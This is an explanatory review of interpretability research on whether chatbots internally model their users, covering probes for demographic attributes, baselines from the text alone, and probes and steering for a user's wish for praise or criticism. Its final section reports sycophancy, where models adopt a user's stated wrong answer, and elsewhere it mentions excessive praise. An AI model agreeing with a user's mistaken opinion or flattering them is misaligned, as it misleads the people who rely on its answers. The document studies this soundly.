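Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), a group that included Viégas and Wattenberg, looked in a real chatbot for the user model that those two had conjectured. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, they trained linear probes for four user attributes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot, which means that anyone can download its parameters and inspect its activations.

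The researchers needed thousands of conversations with users whose age, gender, education and class they knew. Such records are scarce, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write the conversations and play users from given categories. Age had four categories (child, adolescent, adult and older adult), gender had two, and education and class had three each. They dropped a non-binary category, partly because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

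The generators were instructed to let the attribute show. GPT-4 could usually identify it from the finished text, with 88% accuracy for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. This was a check on the labels, but it also means a careful reader could usually infer the attribute from the text alone.

The group trained two probes for each attribute. The *reading probe* uses the chatbot's activation after an added prompt about the user, while the *control probe* uses the activation at the end of the user's message, just before the chatbot answers. The reading probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. The control probes were right between 91% and 96% of the time.

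The control probes score lower, but they are better evidence about ordinary conversation because they read the network at the end of an ordinary message, without the added prompt about who the user is. When that prompt is present, the network might compute the user's traits only because of it.

The group also used the control probes' weights as steering directions. When they steered towards lower socioeconomic status, the chatbot left more expensive flights out of its answer to a question about travelling to Hawaii, although the user had not asked for cheap ones.

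In *What Kind of User Are You?*, a workshop paper by largely the same group, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the claim to several open-weight chatbots. They found that steering the answers to 120 requests had the same effects as stating the user's attribute in the prompt. When they steered the user's socioeconomic status upward in small steps, the prices of the items the chatbot suggested also rose in steps.

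### Nineteen people and a dashboard

In the 2024 study, users also had a dashboard that displayed all four readings beside the conversation, updated them as it went on, and let users override them. The 19 people who tried it liked seeing the readings, which helped them notice biased answers and feel more in control.

The probes' readings were right about 55% of the time at first and 78% after six turns, averaged over the four attributes. Random guesses among the categories would be right about 35% of the time, but in such a small group, always guessing the most common category might do much better. The readings were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). People could see the readings as they typed, which may have changed how they wrote.

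The dashboard misread one user who had written, "I don't own any dresses." The network may have misrepresented the user, or the probe may have misread an internal state that represented her correctly. One way to find out is to check whether the chatbot's answers also fit the dashboard's mistaken description of her.

### How much the words give away

How much a score of 0.96 means depends on the text baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes a scale for such scores and applies it to four well-known probing studies, including the dashboard study.

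Let $T$ be the fact that the probe predicts, $I$ the full input to the network, and $O$ some simpler description of that input. Garg defines the *floor* as

$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)},$$

which is the share of the variation in $T$ that the best possible predictor could explain from $O$ alone. The *ceiling* $\rho_I^2$ is the same quantity with $I$ in place of $O$. The gap between them is the *headroom*, the range in which a probe can show that the network has gone beyond the simple description. If the probe itself scores $R_H^2$, the share of the headroom that it recovers is

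$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}.$$

A probe that does no better than the simple description gets 0, and one that recovers everything the input reveals gets 1. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variation. Nobody can calculate the ceiling for a real conversation, so Garg sets it to 1, which can only make a positive $U_H$ too low. The estimated floor can make $U_H$ too high, because a better classifier might get more out of the same words.

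Garg's method can also support a probe's result. Viégas and Wattenberg had cited the network that learned Othello as a reason to expect user models. In Othello, discs change colour when the opponent traps them. Garg's floor for this network uses a record of who placed each disc, ignoring all later flips, and gets about 80% of the squares right. A linear probe for black, white or empty scores only 74%, but one that predicts whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent scores 99% and recovers 92% of the headroom above the floor. So this network does compute the effect of the flips, and the older claim about it holds when discs are labelled by player to move and opponent instead of by colour.

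For the user attributes, Garg used the conversations the dashboard group had released, between 2,900 and 4,500 for each attribute. The simple description consisted of weighted counts of single words, pairs of adjacent words, and runs of two to four characters. A linear classifier trained on these counts, with no language model involved, did about as well as the probes. The last column of the table gives the classifier's accuracy when Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's.

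| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Text classifier (95% interval) | Text classifier, across generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | no Llama-2-Chat data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.90 |

Every reading probe falls within the classifier's interval, and every control probe scores below the classifier.

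Take gender. Guessing gets half the cases right and the text classifier gets 92%, so only 8 percentage points remain for the network to add. The reading probe gains two of them:

$$U_H = \frac{0.94 - 0.92}{1 - 0.92} = 0.25.$$

Garg calculates from unrounded scores that the probe recovers 27% of the headroom. That share would be 45% if the true floor were at the bottom of its interval (0.89), and zero if it were at the top (0.94). The control probe's share is −9%. Because the headroom is so small, a difference of a point or two changes the result greatly, so Garg relies on the plain comparison of accuracies.

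Most of the words that reveal these attributes are the user's own. A classifier given only the user's side of the conversation still scored 91% on gender. Garg takes the lower scores across generators as a sign that part of the cue comes from the generating model's style, such as a stock way of portraying teenagers.

That explanation doesn't fit the gender results well. The classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations scores 0.95 on that model's conversations and 0.76 on Llama-2-Chat's, but a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scores only 0.77. Changing the generator therefore barely lowers the score, and the wording of Llama-2-Chat's characters seems to reveal less about their gender. The change lowers the score by five points for age and seven for socioeconomic status, which is better evidence that the classifier relies on a generator's habits.

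The same split would test the probes well because it leaves them more headroom. A gender probe trained on GPT-3.5's conversations that scored 0.94 on Llama-2-Chat's would recover $(0.94 - 0.76)/(1 - 0.76)$, or 75%, of the headroom. Garg lists no published probe score for this split.

The published accuracies don't show whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model. A network that only registered the words typical of each category could produce the same scores. But when the words alone give the right answer 97% of the time, even a perfect user model could add only three percentage points. This limit comes from the conversations and would apply to any probe on any network.

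Garg's comparison also has a weakness. For the user attributes, it tests a new classifier on a new split of the data but copies the older scores from the 2024 study, so the two sets of scores may come from different test conversations. This could matter for a gap of one or two points, but probably not for the main finding, which anyone with the released conversations can check in an afternoon.

The re-analysis doesn't cover one result from the 2025 paper, in which probes trained only on role-played conversations identified the self-reported gender of real Reddit commenters with 89.5% accuracy. Quirks of the generated conversations can't explain that accuracy on real comments. But a text classifier trained on the same conversations might also work on Reddit, and without its score nobody can say how much the network's activations added beyond the text.

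### What steering can and cannot add

Garg's critique leaves the steering effects standing. Steering doesn't alter the text, so the words of the message can't account for a different answer.

However, the critique makes the direction harder to interpret, because it comes from a probe trained on the same role-played conversations. Suppose the generators made their upper-class characters talk about fine dining and first-class travel. A probe for class could then succeed by detecting luxury as a topic, and its weights would point towards luxury. Steering along them would raise the prices of the suggested items step by step, just as it would if the direction represented a rich user. The match with stated attributes doesn't distinguish these explanations either, because telling the model that the user is rich may also make luxury more prominent.

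The probes' readings sometimes seem to depend on particular words. *What gives you away*, a 2026 forum post, repeats the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a much smaller chatbot, using 520 pairs of messages that differ in one feature. Adding a single emoji changed the gender reading in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. The probe put the probability that the writer was a man at 0.94 for a neutral message, 0.95 for "My wife and I" and 0.97 for "My husband and I", although most people who write "my husband" are women. A commenter suggested that a male word pushes the reading towards male, whoever the word describes.

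These are single phrases, and the post's author doubts that their order would replicate. The author also mentions a separate check in which the probes for the four attributes did follow the user and not just the general conversation, but gives no figures. When the author retrained the probes on three other chatbots, nearly the same pattern of sensitivities appeared. That could mean that chatbots share a way of representing users, or that the probes have the same confusions because they were trained on the same conversations.

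Even if a direction does represent the user, steering shows only that it can change the answer. To show that the network normally relies on the direction, a researcher has to trace the effect of an ordinary cue through it to the answer. The 2025 paper does part of this with a *causal mediation analysis*, which splits the path into two links. The group measured how attributes in the input change the probe's reading, then changed the activations directly and measured the effect on the output. They found both effects in all the chatbots they tested. But a cue can also affect the answer without going through the direction, as when the word "budget" leads straight to cheap flights. Measuring the two links separately doesn't reveal how much of the cue's effect goes through the direction.

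The missing test is to leave the cue in the message and block the direction that the probe reads. *What gives you away* reports one example, in which a user asks how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. The gender probe gives a 0.88 probability that the user is a man. Adding an emoji changes this to a 0.90 probability that the user is a woman, and the answer includes more about anxiety and reassurance. Steering the activations back towards male, with the emoji still in the message, removed the extra reassurance.

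If that happened reliably over hundreds of messages, it would be good evidence that the emoji affects the answer through this direction. One message isn't enough to show that. The steering also pushed the reading to 0.998, well past the original 0.88, so it may have suppressed the talk of anxiety because it was too strong, not because it restored the state the network would have had without the emoji.

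### Writing by real people

Outside role-play, there is decent evidence that language models can infer attributes from text when asked. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 forum post, gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words from a dating profile and asked it about the writer. It identified gender correctly 86% of the time, education 79% and ethnicity 82%, compared with 50%, 56% and 60% for a baseline that used only the overall proportions. The researchers had first removed profiles with words that stated the writer's gender, which lowered accuracy on gender by only two points. On student essays about set topics, which were too recent to be in the training data, GPT-3.5 still identified gender correctly 80% of the time.

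GPT-3.5 did worse on age and sexual orientation. It was right about age more often than the baseline (66% against 53%), but it was so overconfident that its probabilities were slightly less accurate overall than the baseline's. On sexual orientation it was well below the baseline, which could score 93% by labelling everyone as straight.

These results show that the network contains the knowledge needed to infer things about a writer from their writing, but not that a chatbot makes such inferences without being asked. According to the post, a chatbot may also treat its current user differently from the author of any other text.

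To tell whether a chatbot represents an attribute of its user, researchers need conversations that reveal the attribute when read as a whole but don't make it obvious from the wording. In Garg's terms, the floor has to be low and the ceiling high. If the text doesn't reveal the attribute at all, no network can infer it and every probe will fail. An experimenter could write pairs such as "I'm a nurse and my husband is a plumber" and "I'm a plumber and my husband is a nurse". Both sentences contain the same words, so word counts can't distinguish them, but any competent reader can tell which speaker is the nurse. Pairs of adjacent words still distinguish them, so the test set would need to vary the phrasing and put the facts further apart.

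Natural conversations paired with facts that users reported about themselves would be even stronger evidence. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used two such collections, with 8,011 and 26,521 English conversations. They trained linear probes on two open-weight chatbots, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, and scored them by macro F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and weights rare and common categories equally. In some of the later layers, the probes nearly always scored higher than random guessing and than a baseline that always picks the most common category. But their best scores were only about 40 out of 100 with all the categories, and about 70 when the choice was between two equally common ones.

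The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, to name the attributes of users in the smaller collection. Gender and English proficiency were the only two of seven attributes on which it did better than always naming the most common category.

That is far below 0.98, which suggests that the role-played characters were much easier to read than real people. In other work, probes trained on explicit cues about the user have also failed on natural conversations. Stereotypes may be one reason. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández found that chatbots infer gender and race from stereotypical topics, such as an interest in clothing design. For some groups, the inference persisted even when the user had stated a different identity at the start. An internal state that represents the user could produce such errors, but so would one that only registers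 the topic.

Low scores on natural conversations don't prove that the chatbots lack a user model. In most of the larger collection, people started from one of 560 ready-made prompts. One asked for popular cafés in Pondicherry, and a conversation about cafés may contain little evidence of the user's education, so the ceiling, the best score the text allows, could be low. Garg shows how a lower ceiling can reduce a probe's score, using small transformers trained on an artificial statistical task. When the data became noisier, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe still recovered about 80% of the headroom. Neplenbroek and colleagues compare their probes with guessing rather than with a text classifier, so the floor, the score possible from the text alone, is also unknown.

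Their other experiment bears on how chatbots use such information. They added questions to the end of each conversation, such as what starting salary to ask for in a job offer, and compared the answers. Where the recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the groups furthest apart differed by $342 on average. Recommendations could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

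The topic of the earlier conversation predicted much of this variation. Gemma's recommendations for two users who had discussed different topics differed by $1,677 on average if the users belonged to the same group and by $1,681 if they didn't. For users who had discussed the same topic, the figures were $1,483 and $1,508. Llama tended to recommend higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about job searches. Younger users discuss job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower recommendations on average.

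So a difference between age groups can arise without any state that represents age, as a behaviour-based account predicts. The luxury effect also fits the suspicion that a direction for class may partly represent luxury as a topic. Still, the salary questions already stated the job and the applicant's qualifications, so even a chatbot with an excellent user model would have good reason to ignore the user's age when answering them.

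### From who someone is to what they expect

All these studies concern attributes, which are only indirect evidence of what a user expects, though sometimes the evidence is strong. An eight-year-old and a physics postgraduate who ask about gravity almost certainly want different explanations, and a chatbot that can tell them apart has most of the information it needs to give each a suitable one.

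In most cases, a trait such as education is only a rough guide to what a user expects. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users went to college, and that 70% of those users want a technical answer, compared with 30% of the others. A chatbot with perfect information about each user's education, and nothing else to go on, will give the wanted kind of answer 70% of the time. If it identifies education correctly 94% of the time, it will do so $0.94 \times 0.7 + 0.06 \times 0.3$, or about 68%, of the time. A perfect probe would therefore add only about two points and still leave 30% of users with the wrong kind of answer. A remark like "just the short version, please" would help far more, even though it isn't evidence of the user's schooling.

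A user's expectations also change during a conversation, while attributes such as gender and class stay the same. A woman may want a quick answer about a recipe and then a patient explanation of her tax return. A probe for her gender or class can't detect that change, so some researchers have trained probes on messages with matched wording to detect what a person wants from a reply, such as praise or criticism.

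## Telling whether a person wants praise or criticism

Someone who tells a chatbot about a birdhouse she has just built might want a little recognition, or she might want to know what is wrong with it. The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a speaker *says*, the content of her words, from what she *means*, which includes whatever she intends her listener to gather from them. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding* (2022) gives an example, taken from an earlier test of language models, in which Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party and he replies, "I have to work." Juan means that he can't come, though he has only mentioned his job.

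According to the accounts that *PragReST* (2026) draws on, listeners infer what a speaker means by comparing what she said with what she would probably have said if she had meant something else. Someone who wanted criticism of her birdhouse would probably have asked for it or mentioned a doubt, so "I finished it!" suggests that she wants recognition. Chatbots often respond to such a message with suggestions for improvement anyway. They may fail to infer that she wants recognition, or they may infer it and not act on it.

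### Two wishes with the same ending

In a July 2026 preprint, Kwon searched the activations of six open-weight chatbots, the largest with 14 billion parameters, for signs of what the sender of a message wanted. The 120 messages came in pairs, one pair for each of 60 objects. Both messages in a pair end with the same words, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." They differ only in an earlier clause, where the sender either indicates that they are just sharing the birdhouse and want *recognition*, or asks for a critical *evaluation*.

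Kwon wrote eight phrasings of the clause for each wish and always tested the probe on phrasings it had not seen in training. When Kwon deliberately skipped this precaution, the probe scored 1.00 at every layer, even a very early one, where it may only have recognised particular phrases. The probe reads the activation at the last word of the message. By then the two messages have been identical for a whole sentence, so any difference must come from what the network has carried forward from the earlier clause.

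The probe reached an accuracy of 1.00 in all six chatbots. A classifier that used only word counts scored between 0.46 and 0.48, no better than chance. For age and gender, however, word counts did about as well as the probes.

The word-count baseline is weak, though. It treats "critique" and "tear it apart" as unrelated, so it gets almost no information from a new phrasing. A classifier with some information about word meanings would probably do much better. The score of 0.48 therefore rules out memorised phrases as the explanation, but not a general grasp of what the clause means. Few people would doubt that a modern chatbot understands "be blunt", so the more interesting finding is that the wish is still easy to read at the end of the message, where the chatbot is about to answer.

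The probe also scored 0.99 in *base models*, which have not yet been trained for conversation and only continue text, so they have no user. Kwon connects this result with Jacob Andreas's conjecture that a network trained to predict text comes to represent the person who wrote it. Later training also seems to help. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) asked models at several stages of training why a speaker might prefer one reply to another, and found that both fine-tuning and training on people's preferences improved the answers. The two results are compatible, since a network may hold information about a speaker's intention before it can explain that intention.

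In a harder version, the sender never states the wish, and the network has to infer it from the situation. For instance, the sender might mention that the birdhouse is the first thing he has made since an operation, or that a customer is collecting it tomorrow. The probe's accuracy in this version was 0.87 to 0.95, against 0.65 for word counts. This gain is roughly 63% to 86% of Garg's headroom, the gap between the word-count accuracy and perfect accuracy.

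### Requests and a warm tone

In the main set of messages, people who want an evaluation ask for one, while people who want recognition ask for nothing, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting requests. Kwon rewrote the recognition messages as requests too, such as "please just celebrate this with me". The best probe scores on the four chatbots in this test were 0.96 to 1.00. Word counts now reached 0.69, because people use different words to ask for celebration and criticism.

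Neither set of messages removes both problems. The requests are unmatched in the set with uninformative words, and the words are somewhat informative in the set with matched requests. Still, the probes beat the word counts by a wide margin in both sets, and explaining the two results would take two different shortcuts.

Warmth is harder to separate, because people who want recognition usually sound pleased. Separating the two requires messages from cheerful people who want criticism and from unhappy people who want recognition. Kwon reports that what the sender wants can still be detected separately from warmth. However, probes trained on the original messages scored lower on messages that controlled for requests or warmth, which suggests that the direction they found partly mixes what the sender wants with requests and tone.

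Kwon tested two other pairs of wishes. In one, the sender wants either to vent or to get concrete steps to solve a problem. In a case like this from the advice benchmark in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a user is furious that a coworker took credit for her idea and says she doesn't want advice. The chatbot fails if it sympathises and then suggests talking to her manager. Kwon's probes distinguished the two wishes with 97% and 100% accuracy in the two chatbots tested, but predictions from word counts were 79% accurate. It is difficult to ask to vent without using words that reveal that wish.

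The other pair avoids this because the sender never says what she wants. She describes a difficulty, and only the context suggests whether she wants support or help. Word counts scored 0.57 and the probes 0.71 to 0.86. These scores are the study's best evidence that the result extends beyond praise and criticism, though they are much less striking than a perfect score.

### Knowing the wish and acting on it

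Kwon then examined how the chatbots replied to the 60 messages from senders who wanted recognition. A reply met this wish if it only acknowledged the achievement, without offering feedback, criticism or help. The table shows the share of replies that did so by default and when Kwon steered the chatbots' activations towards recognition.

| Chatbot | By default | Steered towards recognition |
|---|---|---|
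| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Qwen2.5-3B offered unwanted feedback on about 21 of the 60 messages, although the probe could detect what those senders wanted. Kwon concludes that three of the six chatbots represent the wish but often fail to act on it, while the other three mostly do act on it. The division is rough because, with 60 messages, the 95% interval for Qwen2.5-14B (72% to 92%) overlaps the one for Qwen2.5-3B (53% to 77%). Model size doesn't explain the division. Phi-3.5-mini did best, and Qwen2.5-32B, which Kwon tested without steering, followed the wish 78% of the time. Before running the analysis, Kwon also predicted that the direction for the wish would line up better with the start of the reply in the three chatbots that act on it, but it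 did not do so consistently.

The size of the gap depends on how the replies are scored. Kwon's main measure looks for words that offer feedback. A second measure compares the meaning of each reply with typical examples of feedback and acknowledgement. Qwen2.5-7B's default replies matched the user's wish 90% of the time on the second measure, compared with 60% on the main one. Kwon found that the measures disagreed mostly on warm replies that still contained tips, such as "That's fantastic!" followed by a list. That is a good reason to prefer the main measure, although some users might be happy with such a reply.

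Honouring the wish isn't always right. If the entrance hole is too small for any bird, a good friend would say so, even to someone who wants praise. Kwon warns that steering could suppress useful criticism, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats excessive praise as a fault to measure. The experiment tests whether a chatbot can act on a wish it represents, not whether it should.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for gaps between knowing and doing in tests of reasoning about other minds. The model may lack the capacity, have it but not use it unless prompted, or have the right representation but not connect it to its choice of action. Kwon's probe makes the first explanation unlikely for these messages.

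Explicitly telling Qwen2.5-3B what the sender wanted raised its share of suitable replies to 93%. But the instruction supplied the answer, so the model could follow it without using anything it had inferred about the sender. The result therefore doesn't show that the model only needed a reminder. The same applies to *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), which improved replies by telling models which kind of implied meaning was relevant.

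A vague hint would be a better reminder, because the chatbot would still have to work out what the person wants. When Kwon told Qwen2.5-3B only to "consider what this person is looking for", the share of suitable replies fell from 65% to 45%. Kwon thinks the chatbot took the hint as permission to help. General hints can work in other tasks. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) raised scores by up to 9.6% by explaining theories such as Grice's in the prompt. Merely naming the theories raised larger models' scores by about 1–3%. But their tasks tested whether models could interpret what somebody meant, and a chatbot might interpret a message correctly and still reply with a list of tips.

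### Which direction worked

To steer the model, Kwon first used the difference between its average activations when users wanted evaluation and when they wanted recognition, at the layer where the probe scored best. Steering towards evaluation should produce more feedback than steering towards recognition at the same strength, but this direction failed that check. The probe's weights from a later layer gave a direction that passed.

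These two kinds of direction can be very different, as a small example shows. Suppose the two groups of messages differ by 2 units along one axis, on which single messages vary with a standard deviation of 4, and by 1 unit along a second axis, on which the standard deviation is 0.5. The difference between the averages is $(2, 1)$, which points mostly along the first axis. But the groups overlap heavily there, so a classifier does better to rely on the second. If the variation is normal, equal in both groups and independent between the axes, the best weights divide each difference by the variance:

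$$w \propto \left(\frac{2}{4^2}, \frac{1}{0.5^2}\right) = (0.125,\ 4).$$

If the first axis were the tone of the message and the second the sender's wish, the difference between the averages would mainly change the tone. Kwon gives a similar explanation, that this difference mixes the wish with the behaviour that usually goes with it.

The effect of steering also depended on the layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the probe was already perfect at layer 24, but steering there left the share of suitable replies at 67%. Steering at layer 28 raised it to 100%. Kwon interprets this as the network representing the wish before routing it into the reply, but admits that a trait the chatbot does act on might show the same delay. Alternatively, later layers may have undone the early change, because Kwon changed the activation only at the last position in the text and those layers could still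 attend to the clause in which the sender stated her wish.

### What the search costs

Kwon had to search over layers and strengths to find a direction that worked, and such a search can succeed by luck. For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, Kwon chose the setting using one set of messages and tested it on another, and the scores still improved, from 70% to 100% for Qwen and from 53% to 87% for Llama. For the other four chatbots, Kwon chose the layer using the same messages that produced the final scores, which probably makes those scores too high.

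The comparison with random directions is closer than the table suggests. On 24 messages, Qwen2.5-3B offered feedback 17 times when Kwon steered it towards evaluation and 3 times when steered towards recognition, a difference of 14. The best of 48 random directions of equal length produced a difference of 13. For Qwen2.5-7B, the differences were 16 and 15. Since no random direction did as well as the learned one in either chatbot, the p-value is 1/49, or 0.02, the lowest this test could give. But Kwon tested the random directions only at the layer that had worked best for the learned one. A stricter control would repeat the entire search for each random direction and compare the best results.

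Steering late in the network might also only make the reply open with "Congratulations". That didn't happen in Qwen2.5-7B, where the effect was just as large when Kwon ignored the first sentence of each reply. In Qwen2.5-3B, the effect faded in longer replies. Of the 24 replies steered towards recognition, 3 contained feedback when Kwon limited replies to 45 tokens (words or word fragments), and 17 did when the limit was 100. The 98% for Qwen2.5-3B may therefore depend on how much of the reply one reads.

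When Kwon steered towards recognition on messages that explicitly asked for an evaluation, the share of replies with feedback fell from 68% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% in the two Qwen chatbots. We would expect this if the steering had overwritten the chatbot's idea of what the sender wants, but also if the direction only controlled whether the chatbot gives feedback.

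Kwon argues against the switch account by fitting a second direction that separates replies with feedback from replies without it, regardless of what the senders wanted. This direction was nearly at right angles to the wish direction, with a cosine of 0.09 to 0.13. The two directions are therefore different, but this is weak evidence about what the wish direction represents. Most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, and two such directions can still have the same effect on the reply later in the computation. Kwon measured only whether the chatbot offers feedback here, and both accounts predict that this will change.

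Steering failed the test for the wishes for support and for help, because some random directions changed the number of unsolicited solutions more than the learned direction did. The causal evidence is therefore strongest when the sender states her wish outright, which is also when a chatbot least needs to infer anything about her.

Other attempts to improve a model's behaviour by using an internal state that probes can read have gone worse. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 medical cases and found that it recognised only 65 of the 144 emergencies and other hazards. A probe had a 98.2% chance of ranking a hazardous case above a harmless one. Yet their most effective steering of this chatbot corrected only 19 of the 79 hazardous cases it had missed, and caused errors in 4 cases it had got right.

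Basu and colleagues infer a large gap between what the network encodes and what it outputs, but the probe's score may partly reflect where the cases came from. A doctor wrote 132 of the hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients' messages. A probe that only distinguished these two sources would flag 92% of the hazardous cases and clear 73% of the harmless ones.

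Okcu, Wang and colleagues (*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, 2026) studied a language model that moves through a grid to fetch a key and open a door. When they transplanted reasoning text from another decision, the model's choice of move followed the new text. Editing its activations during the reasoning gave them much less control over the move, even though probes could read the relevant facts well.

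A failed edit doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the information. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (2026) considers another explanation, that the probe may have found only one part of a richer representation that governs the action. For example, if Kwon had stopped searching after the first direction failed, the natural conclusion would have been that the wish has no influence on the reply.

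### Whose wish is it?

At the end of the message, the chatbots clearly still carry information about a wish for praise or criticism, and steering gives some reason to think that this information can affect the reply. It is less clear that the information is about the *user*. In the main experiment, only the sender wants anything, so a state that meant "somebody in this text wants praise" would produce the same scores as a state that meant "this user wants praise". The result in base models doesn't help decide between these two readings, because a base model could represent the author of the text or just the kind of text.

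One could separate the two by giving the sender company. Imagine these two messages, each followed by the same sentence about the birdhouse:

- "My sister wants praise for it and I want criticism."
- "My sister wants criticism for it and I want praise."

As in the sentences about the nurse and the plumber, both messages use the same words, and somebody wants praise in each. A probe trained on Kwon's original messages should give opposite readings for the two if it tracks the sender's wish, and the same reading if it tracks whether anyone wants praise. It might instead track whichever wish comes last, so half of the messages should mention the sister second. To test steering in the same way, the experimenter could steer towards recognition and then ask the chatbot what the sister wants. If that answer changes too, the direction represents wanting praise in general rather than this user's wish.

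Work on a direction for pain has raised a similar issue. Its discoverers reported that the direction responds to harm aimed at the model but not to suffering a user describes. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) found this in some early and middle layers, most clearly in Qwen2.5-32B, but results from late layers contradicted it. A direction for the user's wish might likewise be specific to the user in some layers and not others. In Qwen2.5-3B, the steering worked only in late layers.

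An experiment on people suggests a further test. In *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, participants read ambiguous messages that supposedly came from either an adult or a four-year-old, and they were much more likely to look for an implied meaning when they believed an adult had sent the message. In a similar test for a chatbot, the conversation could establish early on that the user is a carpenter preparing for a competition, or a grandfather who has just taken up woodwork. Much later, the user writes, "I finished the birdhouse." If the state is about the user, it should lean towards evaluation for the carpenter and recognition for the grandfather, even though neither has said what they want.

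The steering experiments also leave out most of the responses that a user model should influence, because Kwon measured only whether the reply offers feedback. A chatbot that inferred that the user wanted recognition would presumably suggest showing the birdhouse to her family before sharing it on a woodworking forum, and if she asked for help with a post about it, the chatbot wouldn't end the post with "What should I have done differently?"

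Nobody seems to have repeated the study yet. The related papers from 2025 and 2026 test similar questions, and *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reads and edits a different kind of inferred intent. Kwon has released the messages and the code, and the main experiment on Qwen2.5-3B runs on an ordinary computer without a graphics card, so adding the messages about the sister would take little work.

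## Agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion

When a user says she thinks the answer is B, a chatbot may answer B even though it would have correctly answered C if she had not given her opinion. This form of sycophancy looks like catering to what she expects to hear, and Viégas and Wattenberg thought a user model might explain it. There are also two simpler explanations.

A language model could agree with a user's mistaken opinion without modelling the user in two ways. One is *copying*. Transformers contain parts that find an earlier occurrence of the current words and repeat whatever came next. After "I believe the answer is B", the words "the answer is" would then make B more likely, whatever the question was. The other is *deference to assertions*, where any claim in the text makes the network more likely to give that answer, whoever makes the claim. If a user model is responsible, the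 network has inferred that this particular user wants agreement.

A language model might agree with a user's mistaken opinion because it copies words from the prompt, defers to any stated claim, or uses an internal model of the user. If it copies, it should stop agreeing when the opinion shares no words with the answer. If it defers, it should also agree with claims from a textbook or from nobody in particular. If it uses a model of the user, its response should depend on who is speaking, and it should follow her wishes even when they conflict with her opinion. For example, it should correct a student who wrongly chooses B and says, "I think it's B, but my exam is tomorrow, so tell me if I'm wrong."

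### Seven models and three levels of expertise

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects to seven open-weight models of roughly 7 billion parameters each. They began each prompt with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", naming one of the three wrong options at random. On average, the models picked the user's wrong option 63.7% of the time, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

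Three of the seven models (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) are base models, which aren't trained to please users. They agreed at least as often as many of the chatbots did. When the user claimed to be an expert, for example, Falcon agreed 88% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 46%. So a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that a model is catering to the user.

Wang and colleagues also had the user introduce herself as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert. They report that the introduction changed agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Their full results include slightly larger differences, up to 7.2 points for Pythia, but the effect is small and its direction varies. Llama agreed a little more often with beginners than with experts.

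If the models treated opinions as evidence, expertise should matter a great deal. Suppose a model gives C a probability of 0.7 and the other three options 0.1 each, and the user says B. If she is right 90% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, her opinion multiplies the odds of B against C by

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1/3} = 27,$$

which takes them from 1/7 to about 3.9, and the model should switch to B. If she is right only 40% of the time, the factor is 2, and the model should stay with C.

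A chatbot that carefully weighed evidence would have reason to agree with experts more than with beginners, but one that only tried to please users would not, because a beginner may enjoy agreement just as much. The small effect of expertise is therefore evidence against the idea that chatbots weigh evidence carefully, but not against the idea that they have a model of what the user wants.

### Does the network register expertise at all?

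Wang and colleagues conclude that expertise has no effect because the models do not encode it. They used principal component analysis to project Llama's last-layer activations onto the few directions in which they varied most. They then compared the average activations for the different kinds of prompt by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two averages point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The similarity was 0.903 between beginners and experts and 0.997 between intermediates and experts. Prompts that stated an opinion but no expertise had similarities between −0.955 and −0.998 with the three expertise levels.

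This measure can miss a signal that a probe would find easily. Suppose the averages lie at these points along two directions:

- opinion only: (−9, 0)
- beginner: (3, −0.5)
- intermediate: (3, 0)
- expert: (3, 0.5)

The first direction encodes whether the user introduces herself, and the second encodes her expertise. The cosine similarity is $(9 - 0.25)/9.25 \approx 0.95$ between beginners and experts and about −0.99 between experts and the opinion-only prompts, similar to the published figures. Yet if individual prompts vary by only about 0.1 along the second direction, a probe would sort nearly all of them correctly.

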